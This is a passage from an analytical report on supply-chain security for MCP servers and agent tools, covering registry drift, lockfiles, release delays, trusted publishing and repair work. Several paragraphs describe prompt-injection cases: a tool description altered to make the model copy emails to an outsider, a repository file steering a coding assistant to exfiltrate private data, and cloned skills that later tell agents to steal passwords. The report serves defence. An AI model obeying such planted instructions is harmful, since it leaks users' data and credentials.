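Popular servers also tend to be larger, and larger servers have more findings. If the server with 1,000 stars has 40 files and the one with no stars has ten, the difference in size multiplies the odds by 2.4, raising the odds ratio from 0.18 to 0.43. Across all servers, the two effects cancel out, and the plain correlation between stars and findings is only 0.008. Some of the effect of size may come from the scanner, because each extra file is another chance for a false alarm and the regression counts false alarms as findings.

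The paper also sorts the servers into ten equal groups by popularity and reports that the second-lowest group has the most high-severity findings, at 18.6%. Because 7,156 of the 14,353 servers have no stars, the four lowest groups consist entirely of such servers and can't differ in popularity. This rules out the paper's suggestion that servers in the second-lowest group are visible enough for people to use but not to review. The peak must come from whatever order the servers happened to be in, perhaps because similar servers from one publisher were listed together.

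Recent maintenance shows no reliable effect. The interval runs from 0.89 to 1.68, so recently updated servers could have slightly lower odds of a finding or considerably higher ones. The estimate is imprecise because developers had recently updated most servers, leaving few stale ones to compare. The paper doesn't give the number of stale servers, but the interval's width in its simpler comparison of maintained and stale servers implies roughly 450, or 3% of the total. With so few stale servers, the study can't rule out a moderate benefit from maintenance.

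Archived servers had 1.52 times the odds of a finding, which would raise an 11% chance to about 16%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for stars because the interval starts at 1.05, close to 1, which would mean equal odds. Having a licence made no difference.

Together, the six signs explain little. The model's pseudo-R-squared is 0.05, where 0 means the signs predict no better than giving every server the same probability and 1 means they predict every case perfectly.

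Declaring SSE, an outdated method of connecting to remote servers, in a registry entry was a less familiar but better sign of high-severity findings. Of the 308 servers that declared it, 44.2% had such a finding, compared with 12.3% of servers that used its replacement. Users can see this sign before installing anything, but only 136 of the 1,599 servers with high-severity findings declared SSE.

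### Servers that change under the same name

The registry keeps old versions of its entries, so Kraishan could also measure silent drift, in which a server changes what it advertises or where it points but keeps the same registered identifiers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had drifted silently at least once.

Most of this silent drift is probably harmless. The study counts every change to a server's description as drift, even a corrected typo, and about 90% of the drifting servers had changed their description.

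Redirection is more serious. The registry entries of 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but began sending users to a different host. This could happen because a company moved to another cloud provider or because an attacker took over the entry. Kraishan believes most of the changes were routine, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish these from attacks, and the protocol doesn't notify anyone of the change. Many of the 8,900 servers run only locally and have no remote address, so the rate is higher among those that do. If 36% of the servers have one, the same share as in the registry's version records, the rate among them would be about 12%.

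The registry doesn't record the tools that a server offers, so those tools can change while the registry entry stays the same. This data therefore doesn't include the changes that matter most to an agent.

Half of the servers that changed did so on the day of their first release. Kraishan concludes that a typical user's review is out of date the same day, but this is too strong. The figure covers only the servers that changed, and many early changes are probably corrections that developers make just after publishing. Somebody who installs a server months later would review the corrected version.

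Servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% interval 2.56 to 3.42). If 7% of the stable servers had one, for example, about 18% of the drifting ones would. Kraishan attributes both the drift and the findings to careless development.

This comparison, unlike the regression, doesn't adjust for size or age. A large server with many releases has more chances to change its description and more code for the scanner to flag, so some of the link may only reflect size. Remote servers could also explain part of it, since their addresses can change and they are the most likely to have network exposure. More than 80% of the drifting servers in the example have no high-severity finding, so even if the link is real, silent drift is a reason to look at a server more closely but not to reject it.

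### Flaws, repairs and hijackings

Kraishan measured patterns in the code on one day in August 2026. A developer who works on a server every day may still have copied an unsafe default into it, and that server will have both recent commits and a finding. The study therefore doesn't show that maintenance is useless. It did not measure the outcomes for which maintenance matters most, which are whether the developer would repair the flaw after a report and whether the project would survive an incident.

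| Sign | Flaws in the code now | Repair of a reported flaw | Hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many stars or downloads | Fewer findings than in similar servers without stars | No direct test | May attract attackers |
| Recent commits | No reliable link | Somebody is there to make repairs | Little use |
| Several maintainers | Mixed evidence | Work can continue if one leaves | More accounts to steal |
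| Replies to fault reports | No direct test | Probably the best sign | Little use |
| Archived repository | More findings | Repair is very unlikely | No direct test |
| Licence | No link in MCP servers | No direct connection | No connection |
| Silent drift | More findings | No direct test | A new host needs an explanation |
| High Scorecard result | Fewer open vulnerabilities in npm, perhaps partly by construction | Conflicting results for replacing vulnerable dependencies | Some checks are relevant, but nobody has tested them |

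Recent commits help predict repairs because active projects usually stay active for a while. Tsakpinis and colleagues reconstructed three years of Maintained scores for 3,220 repositories behind Python's most central packages. Their models predicted whether each score would be low, moderate or high one to six months later, and were right about 95% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common level.

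That comparison makes the models look better than it should, because the score covers the past 90 days and next month's score therefore shares about 60 days of data with this month's. Predicting no change might do almost as well, but the researchers didn't test that. This hardly matters to a user, because the current score is probably a fair guide to activity over the next few months. It is a weaker guide to the next few years, and a project can be active without repairing its faults. Even among these central packages, about a third of the scores were 0, though some of the packages with that score may simply be finished.

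Maintainers' responses to earlier reports are more direct evidence, but many MCP servers have received too few reports to judge. If researchers count repairs after version 2.0 of the Python SDK, as suggested earlier, they could also record each server's visible signs of health on the day before the release and see which signs best predicted a repair.

Signs of health are least useful for detecting hijackings, because attackers often choose healthy projects. LiteLLM was popular and actively maintained. A Scorecard check of its repository on the morning of the attack would have shown nothing unusual, because the attackers uploaded their versions straight to PyPI. The usual signs would have improved during the xz Utils attack, since the attacker contributed regularly and became a second maintainer.

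A few of Scorecard's checks cover the ways attackers get in. Dangerous-Workflow looks for unsafe steps in a project's automated processes. Pinned-Dependencies looks for outside software that these processes fetch without pinning it to a fixed version, which can expose a project when a tool like Trivy is compromised. Zahan and colleagues criticised this check for ignoring the files in which npm and PyPI developers normally pin their dependencies, but the files it does read are more relevant here. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, which matches each check to the threats it addresses, links the Maintained check to the risks of using a package rather than those of building or publishing one.

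Even a good predictor of hijackings would raise mostly false alarms, because hijackings are rare. Suppose attackers hijack 10 out of 20,000 servers in a year, and a warning sign flags eight of them but also flags 10% of the others. It would flag 2,007 servers, of which only about one in 250 would be hijacked.

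## What can a team that relies on agent tools do?

The company with the three-server office agent can influence which versions it installs, what each tool can access and how quickly it could switch to another one, even though it can't stop attackers from hijacking a package or make a maintainer answer a fault report. To do that, it first needs a list of the software it runs.

### Listing the components

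The agent's settings file lists three servers. Because agent applications have no common manifest, somebody also has to find the equivalent file for every other agent in the company. For each server, the team records the launch command or web address, the version, the credentials it receives and the person responsible for it.

To find the packages that the two local servers depend on, the team installs each server in its own folder and keeps the lockfile that npm creates. The lockfile names every package in the tree, down to `isexe`, so when a bad release is reported, the team can search the file to see whether the company has it. A list of only the packages the team chose to install would miss some cases. According to HackerNoon, the researcher who discovered the LiteLLM malware hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM but received it through an MCP plugin for the code editor Cursor.

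The company has no lockfile for the email server, so the team can ask the provider which SDK version it runs, how fast it installs security fixes and whether it announces changes to its tools. If the provider doesn't answer, the team should record the packages as unknown, because a blank entry could be taken to mean that the server has no dependencies.

### Ranking them

A simple score can show where to spend effort first:

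priority = access × servers affected × working days to replace

A component's access score is 1 if it can read only public data, 2 if it can read private data, and 3 if it can also change records, send messages or read stored passwords. Suppose the database server's owner has archived its repository, and the agent used the browser server only twice last month.

| Component | Access | Servers affected | Days to replace | Priority | Decision |
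|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript SDK | 3 | 2 | 10 | 60 | Keep |
| Email server | 3 | 1 | 5 | 15 | Keep, and prepare a replacement |
| Database driver | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | Keep |
| Database server | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | Replace, or copy and maintain |
| `isexe` | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Keep |
| Browser server | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Remove |

`isexe` runs inside the database server's process, so malicious code in it could do anything the server can.

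The team can count the affected servers from the lockfiles and check access from the permissions, although the scale from 1 to 3 is arbitrary. The replacement times are guesses until somebody tries a replacement. The SDK stays in first place as long as replacing it would take more than two and a half days, so that result is fairly safe. The email server's position is less certain, because its score would fall to 6, level with the database server, if replacing it took two days instead of five.

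The score ranks components by the consequences of failure and doesn't account for how likely each one is to fail. Stars and health scores are too weak as predictors to estimate that likelihood for a single tool.

A tool with a low score may also be worth removing. The browser server ranks last because it is easy to replace, and it is used only twice a month, so an employee can open the web page instead. Without it, the SDK and `isexe` each affect only one server, which halves their scores.

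Replacing the archived database server with a maintained alternative is usually better than copying its code and maintaining the copy. Copying makes sense if the server is small, no good alternative exists and a named employee has time for the work. A typical popular server is short enough for one developer to read, but that developer must also follow security reports for its dependencies and adapt the copy when the SDK changes.

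### Fixing the versions

Pinning a server in its launch command still leaves its dependencies free to change. In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) measured how little this kind of pinning achieves. They reconstructed the dependency trees of npm packages and GitHub projects at different dates over a year and counted the floating dependencies, whose declared version ranges accept future releases, including hijacked ones.

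Their model implies that pinning every direct dependency reduces the number of floating dependencies by only about 12% in a tree of 100 packages, and increases it in trees of more than 498. This is because npm installs one copy of a library if a single version suits every package that needs it. Pins make such a version harder to find, so npm installs extra copies, which can have floating dependencies of their own.

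He and colleagues advise application developers to save a lockfile with the project instead, as 44% of the GitHub repositories in their data did. The team needs its own lockfile because npm doesn't pass on the `package-lock.json` that the server's developer used. The team installs the server with `npm ci`, which follows the lockfile exactly, and changes the agent's settings to start that copy instead of calling `npx`.

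A lockfile blocks fixes as well as attacks until someone updates it. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) attributes much of npm's exposure to known flaws to slow adoption of fixes, and recommends version ranges over pins. This advice is compatible with using a lockfile because the two practices suit different people. The developer of a published server should specify version ranges for its dependencies so that users can receive fixes, while the company that runs the server should lock the whole dependency tree and update it on a schedule.

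Automatic update requests help keep that schedule. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) found that, in Java packages, most of the delay in adopting a fix came before anyone opened an update request. Delays were shortest in projects where the update program Dependabot proposed each new version, but few projects used it that way.

Lockfiles normally also store an integrity hash for each package, a short code that the installer calculates from the package's contents. If the contents have changed, the new hash won't match the stored one and the installer should stop. *package manager trends* (2026) reports that the installer pnpm now always stops on a mismatch and rejects lockfile entries without a hash.

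Hashes matter most for code that comes straight from GitHub, where an owner can move a version label to different code. The attackers who compromised Trivy did this, according to HackerNoon. On npm and PyPI, nobody can replace the files of a published version. A hash can't show that the original file was safe. If the first file the team installs is malicious, the lockfile will contain that file's hash.

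### Checking a remote server

Pins, lockfiles and hashes don't protect a team from changes to the email server, because its provider can replace the software at any time. The protocol offers little protection either. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, points out that MCP requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity or contents. A provider can therefore offer harmless tools until users have approved them, then change what the tools do.

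The team can build its own check. It saves the server's approved address and its full answer to a `tools/list` request, including every tool's name, description and expected inputs. A small program between the agent and the server then requests the list at each connection and compares it with the saved copy. If a tool has changed, the program blocks it and shows an employee the difference. For example, if the description of the tool for sending email gained a sentence telling the model to copy every message to an outside address, the employee would see that sentence before it reached the model.

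Most alerts will be for harmless changes, since providers change their tools often. The team can reduce the number of alerts by approving only the tools the agent needs and hiding the rest from the model. A larger weakness is that the provider can change a tool's code without changing its description. A scheduled test email would show that the tool still delivers messages, but not whether the provider keeps a copy.

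### What a release delay prevents

A release delay makes the installer ignore any version that has been public for less than a set time. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much this would help. It reconstructs 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 in which somebody used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of npm or PyPI packages.

The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A one-day delay before installing new releases would have kept out 36 of them. A three-day delay would have kept out 40, the same number as a seven-day delay, because those 40 were all removed within 2.5 days. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

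The sample favours delays because it contains only attacks that somebody discovered and explained. It also leaves out attackers who earn a maintainer's trust, as in the xz Utils case, where the backdoor was publicly available for weeks. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that a delay does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems. Replaying old attacks is also only indirect evidence, and nobody appears to have compared infections among teams with and without a delay.

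Both languages in the office agent now have installers that can delay new releases. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) lists npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and Deno for JavaScript, and pip, uv and Poetry for Python. Ruby's Bundler also has this feature. It was still under discussion for Go, Composer and Dart, and the paper reports finding no discussion of it for the Java tools Maven and Gradle.

Several details can leave a team with less protection than it expects:

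- pnpm has had a one-day delay by default since version 11, but Santos-Grueiro found that this default still accepts a newer release if no older one fits. Setting the delay explicitly makes it strict.
- An installation from a lockfile ignores the delay, as AWS's *Secure your npm and pip package updates in Amazon Linux* explains. The delay has to be in force when the team updates the lockfile.
- A delay in one project's settings doesn't cover a package that an employee installs separately, so AWS sets it for the whole machine.
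- Old versions of pip ignore the setting without a warning.

There is no agreement on how long to wait before updating to a new release. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories had turned on Dependabot's optional delay by the end of April 2026, most often for seven days (*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, 2026). In July, GitHub made three days the default (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). Tanaka and colleagues say their data doesn't show that either length is best. Tassio (2026) recommends eight days, based on how long people took to detect malware on npm.

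### Is three days worth it?

A delay also postpones every fix. Suppose the company reinstalls its two local servers every night without a lockfile, using the newest versions allowed.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that attackers hijack a package in the tree | 5% | Guess |
| Chance that a nightly installation happens while the bad release is online | 13% | 3.1 hours out of 24 |
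| Security fixes in the tree per year | 20 | Guess |
| Share of flaws that attackers anywhere exploit before the three days are over | 0.35% | Estimate from 2026 data |
| Chance that they use such a flaw against this company in those three days | 5% | Guess |

Without a delay, the chance of installing malware in a year is 5% × 13%, or 0.65%, and the delay removes nearly all of it. Postponing repairs adds a risk of 20 × 0.35% × 5%, or 0.35%, so the delay lowers the total risk by only slightly less than 0.3 percentage points. If the last guess were 10% instead of 5%, the added risk would be 0.70% and the delay would do slightly more harm than good.

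The 0.35% comes from figures on exploited flaws. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 flaws that were first reported as exploited in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the roughly 35,400 flaws published in that time. Exploitation of 116 of them (23.43%) had begun by the day of publication. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists another 75 for which it began between one and 31 days afterwards. If those 75 were spread evenly over the 31 days, about seven were exploited within three days of publication, which brings the total to 123 out of 35,400.

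If all 75 fell within three days, the share would be 0.54%. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) also supports the estimate, as it found that attackers had exploited 0.9% of flaws within two months. The rate for agent tools could be lower, because a third of the exploited flaws were in website management systems.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports a much more alarming trend, with the median time from disclosure to exploitation falling from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. This median covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited. If it groups flaws by year of disclosure, it also makes recent years look worse than they are, because a flaw disclosed in 2026 can't yet have gone two years before its first attack.

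The result also depends on how often the team updates. If it uses a lockfile and updates it once a week, the chance that an update coincides with a bad release falls to about 2% (3.1 hours out of 168). The risk of malware is then about 0.1% a year, or somewhat more because a few bad releases stay online for days. Under the same guesses, a three-day delay on every update would add more risk than it removes.

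### When to let a security fix through

Most of the added risk disappears if security fixes skip the delay. For a single fix, the team has to compare the risk of installing it now with the risk of waiting. If the tree receives 1,500 releases a year, which is another guess, a 5% yearly chance of one hijacked release means about one release in 30,000 is malicious. Waiting three days with an average flaw carries a risk of 0.35% × 5%, or about one in 5,700.

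Installing the fix now is therefore about five times less likely than waiting to lead to an attack. Waiting may still be better, because malware in a package runs immediately and can steal every password it finds, while many flaws are hard to exploit. If malware would do ten times as much damage as an exploited flaw, waiting is the better choice for an average flaw. But if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, waiting carries the full 5% risk, 1,500 times the risk of a malicious release, so making an exception and installing the fix immediately is clearly better. Garrity notes that US government guidance now calls for patching within as little as three days in such cases, so a three-day delay would take up all of that time.

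Tools make exceptions to the delay in different ways. Dependabot opens security updates immediately, and npm version 12 warns the user when the delay blocks a fix. AWS offers one script for npm and one for pip that lift the delay only for packages with known flaws. The pip script installs the version listed as fixed in the security advisory. The npm script installs the newest version, which could be a malicious release published an hour earlier. A team that uses the npm script should change it to install the fixed version.

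These exceptions only work once someone has published an advisory, often well after the fix. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined flaws whose records link to a fix on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, developers had made the fix public before the flaw was disclosed, by a median of 18 days. If they also released it promptly, a three-day delay would usually end before the disclosure, and the calculation above overstates the harm from waiting. An attacker who studies code changes could still find the flaw in the meantime, with no advisory to trigger the exception.

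### Does a delay depend on other people's misfortune?

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that waiting to install new releases protects a team only if somebody else installs the bad release first and notices the damage. If everyone waited three days, it argues, the attack would be discovered three days later. In carlana's discussion thread about the essay, the person who first proposed the delays replied that security companies find most malware by scanning new packages, and gave LiteLLM as an example.

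LiteLLM is a poor example because a crash on a user's machine exposed the malware. The quick removal of the rarely downloaded Agent Framework versions supports the reply better, and npm now scans packages when developers publish them, as GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026) describes. The objection still holds for malware that scanners miss. If every team delayed, nobody would run that malware until the delay ended, so waiting would gain nothing.

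### Limiting the damage

Some attacks will get through, so the team should also limit what each server can reach. By default, a local server can read everything the employee running it can read, including passwords for unrelated services.

The database server needs one credential, for an account that can read the orders table and nothing else. The team can run the server in a container with its own file system and allow it to connect only to the database's address. Malware in `isexe` could then read orders but would find no other passwords, and it couldn't send the orders directly to an attacker's website. The server's access score would fall from 3 to 2.

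If the company keeps its browser server, it can't restrict that server's connections as tightly, because the server has to visit websites. The server should therefore hold no credentials and have no access to company files. The email provider should get a token for a separate mailbox that contains only the agent's messages, and the team should know how to cancel the token.

JavaScript installers have also closed one common way for malware to start. Packages could previously run scripts during installation, but npm 12 blocks these scripts unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Malicious code elsewhere in the package will still run when the server loads that code.

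Containers don't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Shen and colleagues describe an attack in which a coding assistant read a malicious file in a public GitHub repository. The file's instructions led the assistant to use a second tool to take data out of private repositories, even though every tool worked as intended. Instructions in a web page or an incoming email could similarly lead the office agent to look up customers and send the list to a stranger. The team can reduce this risk by requiring an employee to approve any email to a new recipient.

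### Preparing for an outage

An agent can hang if a server never answers, so every call needs a time limit. The right response to a timeout depends on the tool. The agent can safely repeat a database query after ten seconds without an answer. It shouldn't automatically repeat a request to send an email, because the provider may have sent the message without confirming it. The agent should first check the sent folder or ask an employee.

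A fallback can be as simple as having an employee run a saved query by hand if the database server fails. The agent should then report that it couldn't reach the database, since a model that receives no data may still produce a plausible number. The team should also keep its own copies of the packages listed in its lockfiles, in case a registry blocks clean versions along with malicious ones, as PyPI did with LiteLLM.

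The team needs a tested replacement for each of its most important tools, because an untested one may no longer work when the team needs it. A team that chose a working backup from the remote servers in *MCPEvol-Bench* and did not check it for twelve weeks would have had at least a 28% chance of finding it broken. A monthly test using ten standard requests with known correct answers would reveal most such failures.

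### When does a second supplier help?

The second section compared backups that fail independently with ones that always fail together. Most real pairs lie in between. Suppose each of two servers has a 1% chance of failing in a year, and a share β of those failures comes from something they have in common. The chance of losing both is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

where p is the 1%. With nothing in common, this is 0.01%. If only a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, it rises to 0.11%, and if half do, to 0.5%. Nobody has measured β for MCP servers, but the formula shows that even a small overlap matters more than the quality of either server.

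The team can compare lockfiles to find dependencies that its servers share. Two TypeScript database servers from different companies will probably both contain the same SDK and therefore `isexe`, so a bad release of either package could disable both servers. A Python server is a better backup for a TypeScript one because they share no npm packages, although both still fail if the database does.

A team can find out what software a remote server depends on only by asking its provider. Two email providers, for example, may run the same Python SDK on the same cloud platform. The same problem applies to a HackerNoon article that advises replacing LiteLLM with a paid online gateway and recommends one such product. The switch removes LiteLLM from the team's own machines, but the gateway's provider could be using the same library, and the team could no longer lock its version.

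A second supplier also gives attackers a second way in, because compromising either server is enough if both always have access to the database. The team can avoid most of this added risk by keeping the backup's credentials disabled except during tests and outages.

### Signs that should prompt action

None of these signs proves that a tool is unsafe, but each is a reason to do something specific.

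| Sign | What to do |
|---|---|
| The owner archives or deprecates the project | Look for unrepaired flaws, then choose a replacement or a maintained copy |
| A new owner or maintainer takes over | Stay on the locked version and read the code changes before updating |
| A remote server's address or tool descriptions change | Block the changed tools until the provider confirms the change through another channel |
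| Nobody answers a security report | Reduce the tool's access and start testing a replacement |

A change of owner deserves attention even if the project was abandoned and needed a new owner. *package manager trends* reports that in 2026 the AUR, a collection of user-maintained packages for Arch Linux, stopped letting people adopt abandoned packages after two takeovers.

A team that reports a security flaw should worry more if the maintainers don't reply than if the repair is slow. Figures from Shi, Fu and colleagues suggested that repairs take 64 days on average. If an open flaw is equally likely to be repaired on any day, 63% would still be open after a month, so a month's wait for a fix is normal. But maintainers replied to nearly all the reports in that study, so a team that has heard nothing after a month should assume that no fix is coming.

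## What can registries, funders and governments do?

The team with the office agent can check its email server's tool list for changes, but every other customer of that provider has to build the same check. A registry could do it once for all of them. Registries can also block a malicious release for everybody, which no single team can do. Funders and governments can influence whether anyone is available to repair a flaw.

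### What the registries do now

The official MCP registry, which is still in preview, requires publishers to prove they control the GitHub account or web domain in each server's name, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*. The registry leaves security scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. This works poorly for remote servers, which users don't install from a package registry. If the marketplace doesn't check them either, they may not be checked at all.

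The Model Context Protocol registry removes malware, spam and servers that don't work, but it keeps servers with security flaws. Its moderation policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". There is a case for keeping flawed servers, since many get repaired and removing an entry doesn't delete installed copies. But a warning label would help people who are about to install a flawed server.

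| Safeguard | Official MCP registry | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on who publishes | Control of a GitHub account or domain | Login, token or trusted publishing | Token or trusted publishing |
| Malware scan | Left to others | Before release | Outside researchers scan new packages |
| Protection against altered versions | Old entries can't change, but they omit tools | Files can't change | Files can't change |
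| Sign that maintenance has ended | "Deprecated" status | Deprecation notice | Archived status |
| Response to malware | Marks the entry as deleted | Removes it | Quarantines the project, then removes the malware |

### Changes that a registry could announce

Publishers can't alter a version's entry in the MCP registry after they submit it, according to Model Context Protocol. But the entries have no field for tool definitions, the names and descriptions that the model reads. Kraishan proposes that the registry store these for every version and publish the differences in machine-readable form. A host could then warn its users about any change.

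This is feasible for open-source servers, since Kraishan's program extracted 69,027 tool definitions from 4,238 repositories. Remote servers are harder because the registry would have to request the list from the live server, which may require a login and could send the registry a different list from the one users get. Hosts could catch that by comparing the two lists.

Kraishan also wants hosts to ask for the user's consent again when a remote server moves to a different host address. Too many requests would teach people to click "yes" without reading, but these moves made up only 441 of the 16,627 changes that Kraishan counted across 8,900 servers. If the average server had been listed for half of the registry's eleven months, a user with ten typical servers would see about one request a year.

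Showing which projects have ended would take even less work. According to Glama (2026), the registry marks each server as active, deprecated or deleted, but none of these statuses means that the owner has archived the repository or that the repository has disappeared. Kraishan's program collected this information from GitHub, along with the source code, in about eight hours. The registry could repeat the lookup every week and send the results to hosts, since the archived reference servers showed that a notice on a web page isn't enough.

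The same channel could carry recalls. When the registry deletes a malicious server, it keeps the entry readable and changes its status. Marketplaces might copy the change within an hour, which would stop new installations from those marketplaces, but existing users won't find out unless their host checks the status before starting the server.

Registries need separate rules for abandoned packages. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) reports that a developer paid eight dollars for the expired email domain of an npm package's only author. A password reset could then have let him send code to roughly 70,000 companies. npm now blocks publishing from high-impact accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address, but the developer said this would have made no difference. An author who has let a domain expire is unlikely to object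 within that time.

The MCP registry could face a similar problem, because someone who buys an expired domain can prove control of it. A safer rule would treat a new owner as a new publisher. The registry could keep the old versions under the old name, announce the transfer and require existing users to accept the new owner before their hosts install anything that owner publishes. A dishonest owner then couldn't use an ordinary update to reach users who hadn't accepted the transfer, though an honest owner would lose some users who never respond.

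### How trusted publishing works

The attackers who hijacked LiteLLM used a stolen publishing token that stayed valid until somebody cancelled it. Trusted publishing does away with such tokens. npm introduced it in July 2025, and PyPI and RubyGems also offer it. For an npm package developed on GitHub, npm's documentation and later news reports describe these steps:

1. In the package's settings, the maintainer names the GitHub repository and the workflow file (the script for automated releases) that may publish it.
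2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. npm compares the token with the maintainer's settings.
4. If they match, npm issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes.
5. The workflow uploads the release. If the package and repository are both public, npm adds provenance, a signed record of where the workflow built the release.

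With trusted publishing, a stolen credential will usually have expired before a thief can use it. But an attacker who controls the workflow can still publish a malicious release with genuine provenance, which shows where the release came from but not whether it is safe. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an npm package compromised in this way.

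Staged publishing addresses this by holding each release the workflow uploads until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. An attacker would need both the workflow and the maintainer's login. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that the maintainer can't approve a release until npm has finished scanning it for malware. Trusted publishing settings created since 3 September 2026 allow only staged releases unless the maintainer chooses otherwise, while older ones keep their previous permissions.

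Maintainers can also undo much of the benefit of trusted publishing by leaving an old token in their release process. npm accepts old tokens until maintainers turn that option off, so a thief could still steal and use one. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, has advised against trusted publishing for high-value packages until npm improves it. The foundation says that the controls are incomplete and that small differences in spelling can make settings fail. Staged publishing adds some of the missing controls.

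Some developers would prefer authors to sign releases with their own keys, as Linux distributions have done since the 1990s. In the discussion that InfoQ summarises, supporters complained that npm had rejected this for a decade. Opponents replied that a compromised release system would sign malware too. Whether signing helps depends on where the author keeps the key. A key on a separate device would have stopped someone who had only LiteLLM's publishing token, but a key stored in the release process could have leaked with the token.

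### A flaw in a shared safeguard

In October 2026, the company Bloom Security disclosed a mistake in the third step. GitHub gives every repository a number that stays the same when the owner renames or transfers the repository. The signed token included that number, but npm checked only the repository's name. If a maintainer gave up the name, a stranger could register it and publish new versions of the package without stealing anything.

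Bloom Security counted more than 1,500 packages at risk. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) puts their combined downloads at more than a million a month, about 1% of LiteLLM's. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. Provenance would not have alerted users, because it would have shown the repository name they expected.

The accounts differ slightly on which packages were at risk. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that only packages that had never published a release from the named repository were at risk, because the first release tied the settings to the repository's permanent number. Zorz notes that GitHub didn't say in its statement whether it had retroactively tied older settings to the number. Maintainers who have renamed a repository should therefore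 check their settings.

GitHub's fix, announced on 2 October, makes new settings expire after 48 hours unless the maintainer publishes a release in that time. The expiry also removes permissions that someone set up and forgot.

The flaw is another case of the monoculture problem described in the second section. A single mistake by npm put 1,500 packages at risk, even though their maintainers had adopted the recommended protection. One change could also protect them all, including any whose maintainers had stopped paying attention, but only GitHub could make it, and it came 118 days after Bloom Security's report. Bloom Security says that six follow-up messages after 8 July went unanswered.

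The naming flaw is a weak argument for returning to permanent tokens, because attackers used stolen tokens against both LiteLLM and MemOS in 2026, while no attack through the flaw is known. It is a better argument for having outsiders test registries and for setting deadlines for registries to fix what the testers find.

The MCP registry had a comparable flaw in how it checked the ownership of container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* reports that if the service storing an image was refusing requests because it had received too many, the registry skipped the check and accepted the entry. For other package types, the registry rejected the entry when a lookup failed, which is safer.

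Registry checks matter more when agents install packages that no person has looked at. Bloom Security estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and nearly 350 on a developer's. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) gives the underlying rates as three agents on an average machine, each installing 0.3 to 1.2 packages a day. That comes to 27 to 108 packages a month, a range that includes the estimate of 70.

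The second is less clear. Adebayo reports two to three installations a day for developers' machines, which would be at most 90 a month. The estimate of 350 makes sense only if that rate is per agent and each machine runs about five agents. The data also comes from dozens of organisations that Bloom Security monitors, so it may not represent other companies.

### Cloned skills on skills.sh

Checking a tool only when its developer submits it misses harmful changes made later. Attackers exploited this gap on skills.sh, a public registry of agent skills run by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes findings the security company Zenity Labs released in August 2026. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names, left them harmless while they gained users, and later added instructions for the agent to collect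 passwords and send them away.

Even a perfect scan on the first day would have found nothing malicious, because the skill was still harmless. To catch the attack, the registry would have had to notice that the skill copied another publisher's work, or scan it again after each change. It could also have held back changed versions until existing users agreed to them. Relying on install counts would have made matters worse, because the attackers gained installs by waiting.

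One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installations. Like LiteLLM's download count, this figure does not measure the number of victims, and some installations probably came before the malicious change. Zenity Labs could not say how many people had lost data. It also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names that it believes attackers had reserved for later.

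Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity Labs identified, but users have to delete installed copies themselves. The case is good evidence that vetting on skills.sh failed, but it doesn't show how effective stricter vetting would be, because nobody has compared the number of malicious skills there with the number in a registry that checks every change.

### Who checks and repairs what AI finds?

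Even with better registries, people will have to repair the listed tools, and AI is adding to that work by making flaws easy to find. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, describes how Trend Micro used AI to search more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers.

| Stage | Possible flaws |
|---|---|
| First AI agent flags everything suspicious | 17,558 |
| Same model removes obvious mistakes | Just over 15,000 |
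| Researchers draw a random sample | 2,287 |
| A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, checks the sample | 438 |
| People confirm that attackers could exploit the flaw | 93 |

The 93 confirmed flaws are 4.1% of the possible flaws in the sample. At that rate, about 610 of all 15,000 possible flaws would be real. The 93 flaws were in 68 repositories, so at the same ratio the 610 would be in about 450 repositories, or 2.4% of the 19,000. Oliveira and Fiser estimate that about 770 repositories are vulnerable, but they get this figure by applying the 4.1% to repositories instead of possible flaws. The number of real flaws would be higher than 610 if the second model wrongly discarded some, up to about 1,000 if it missed 40% of them.

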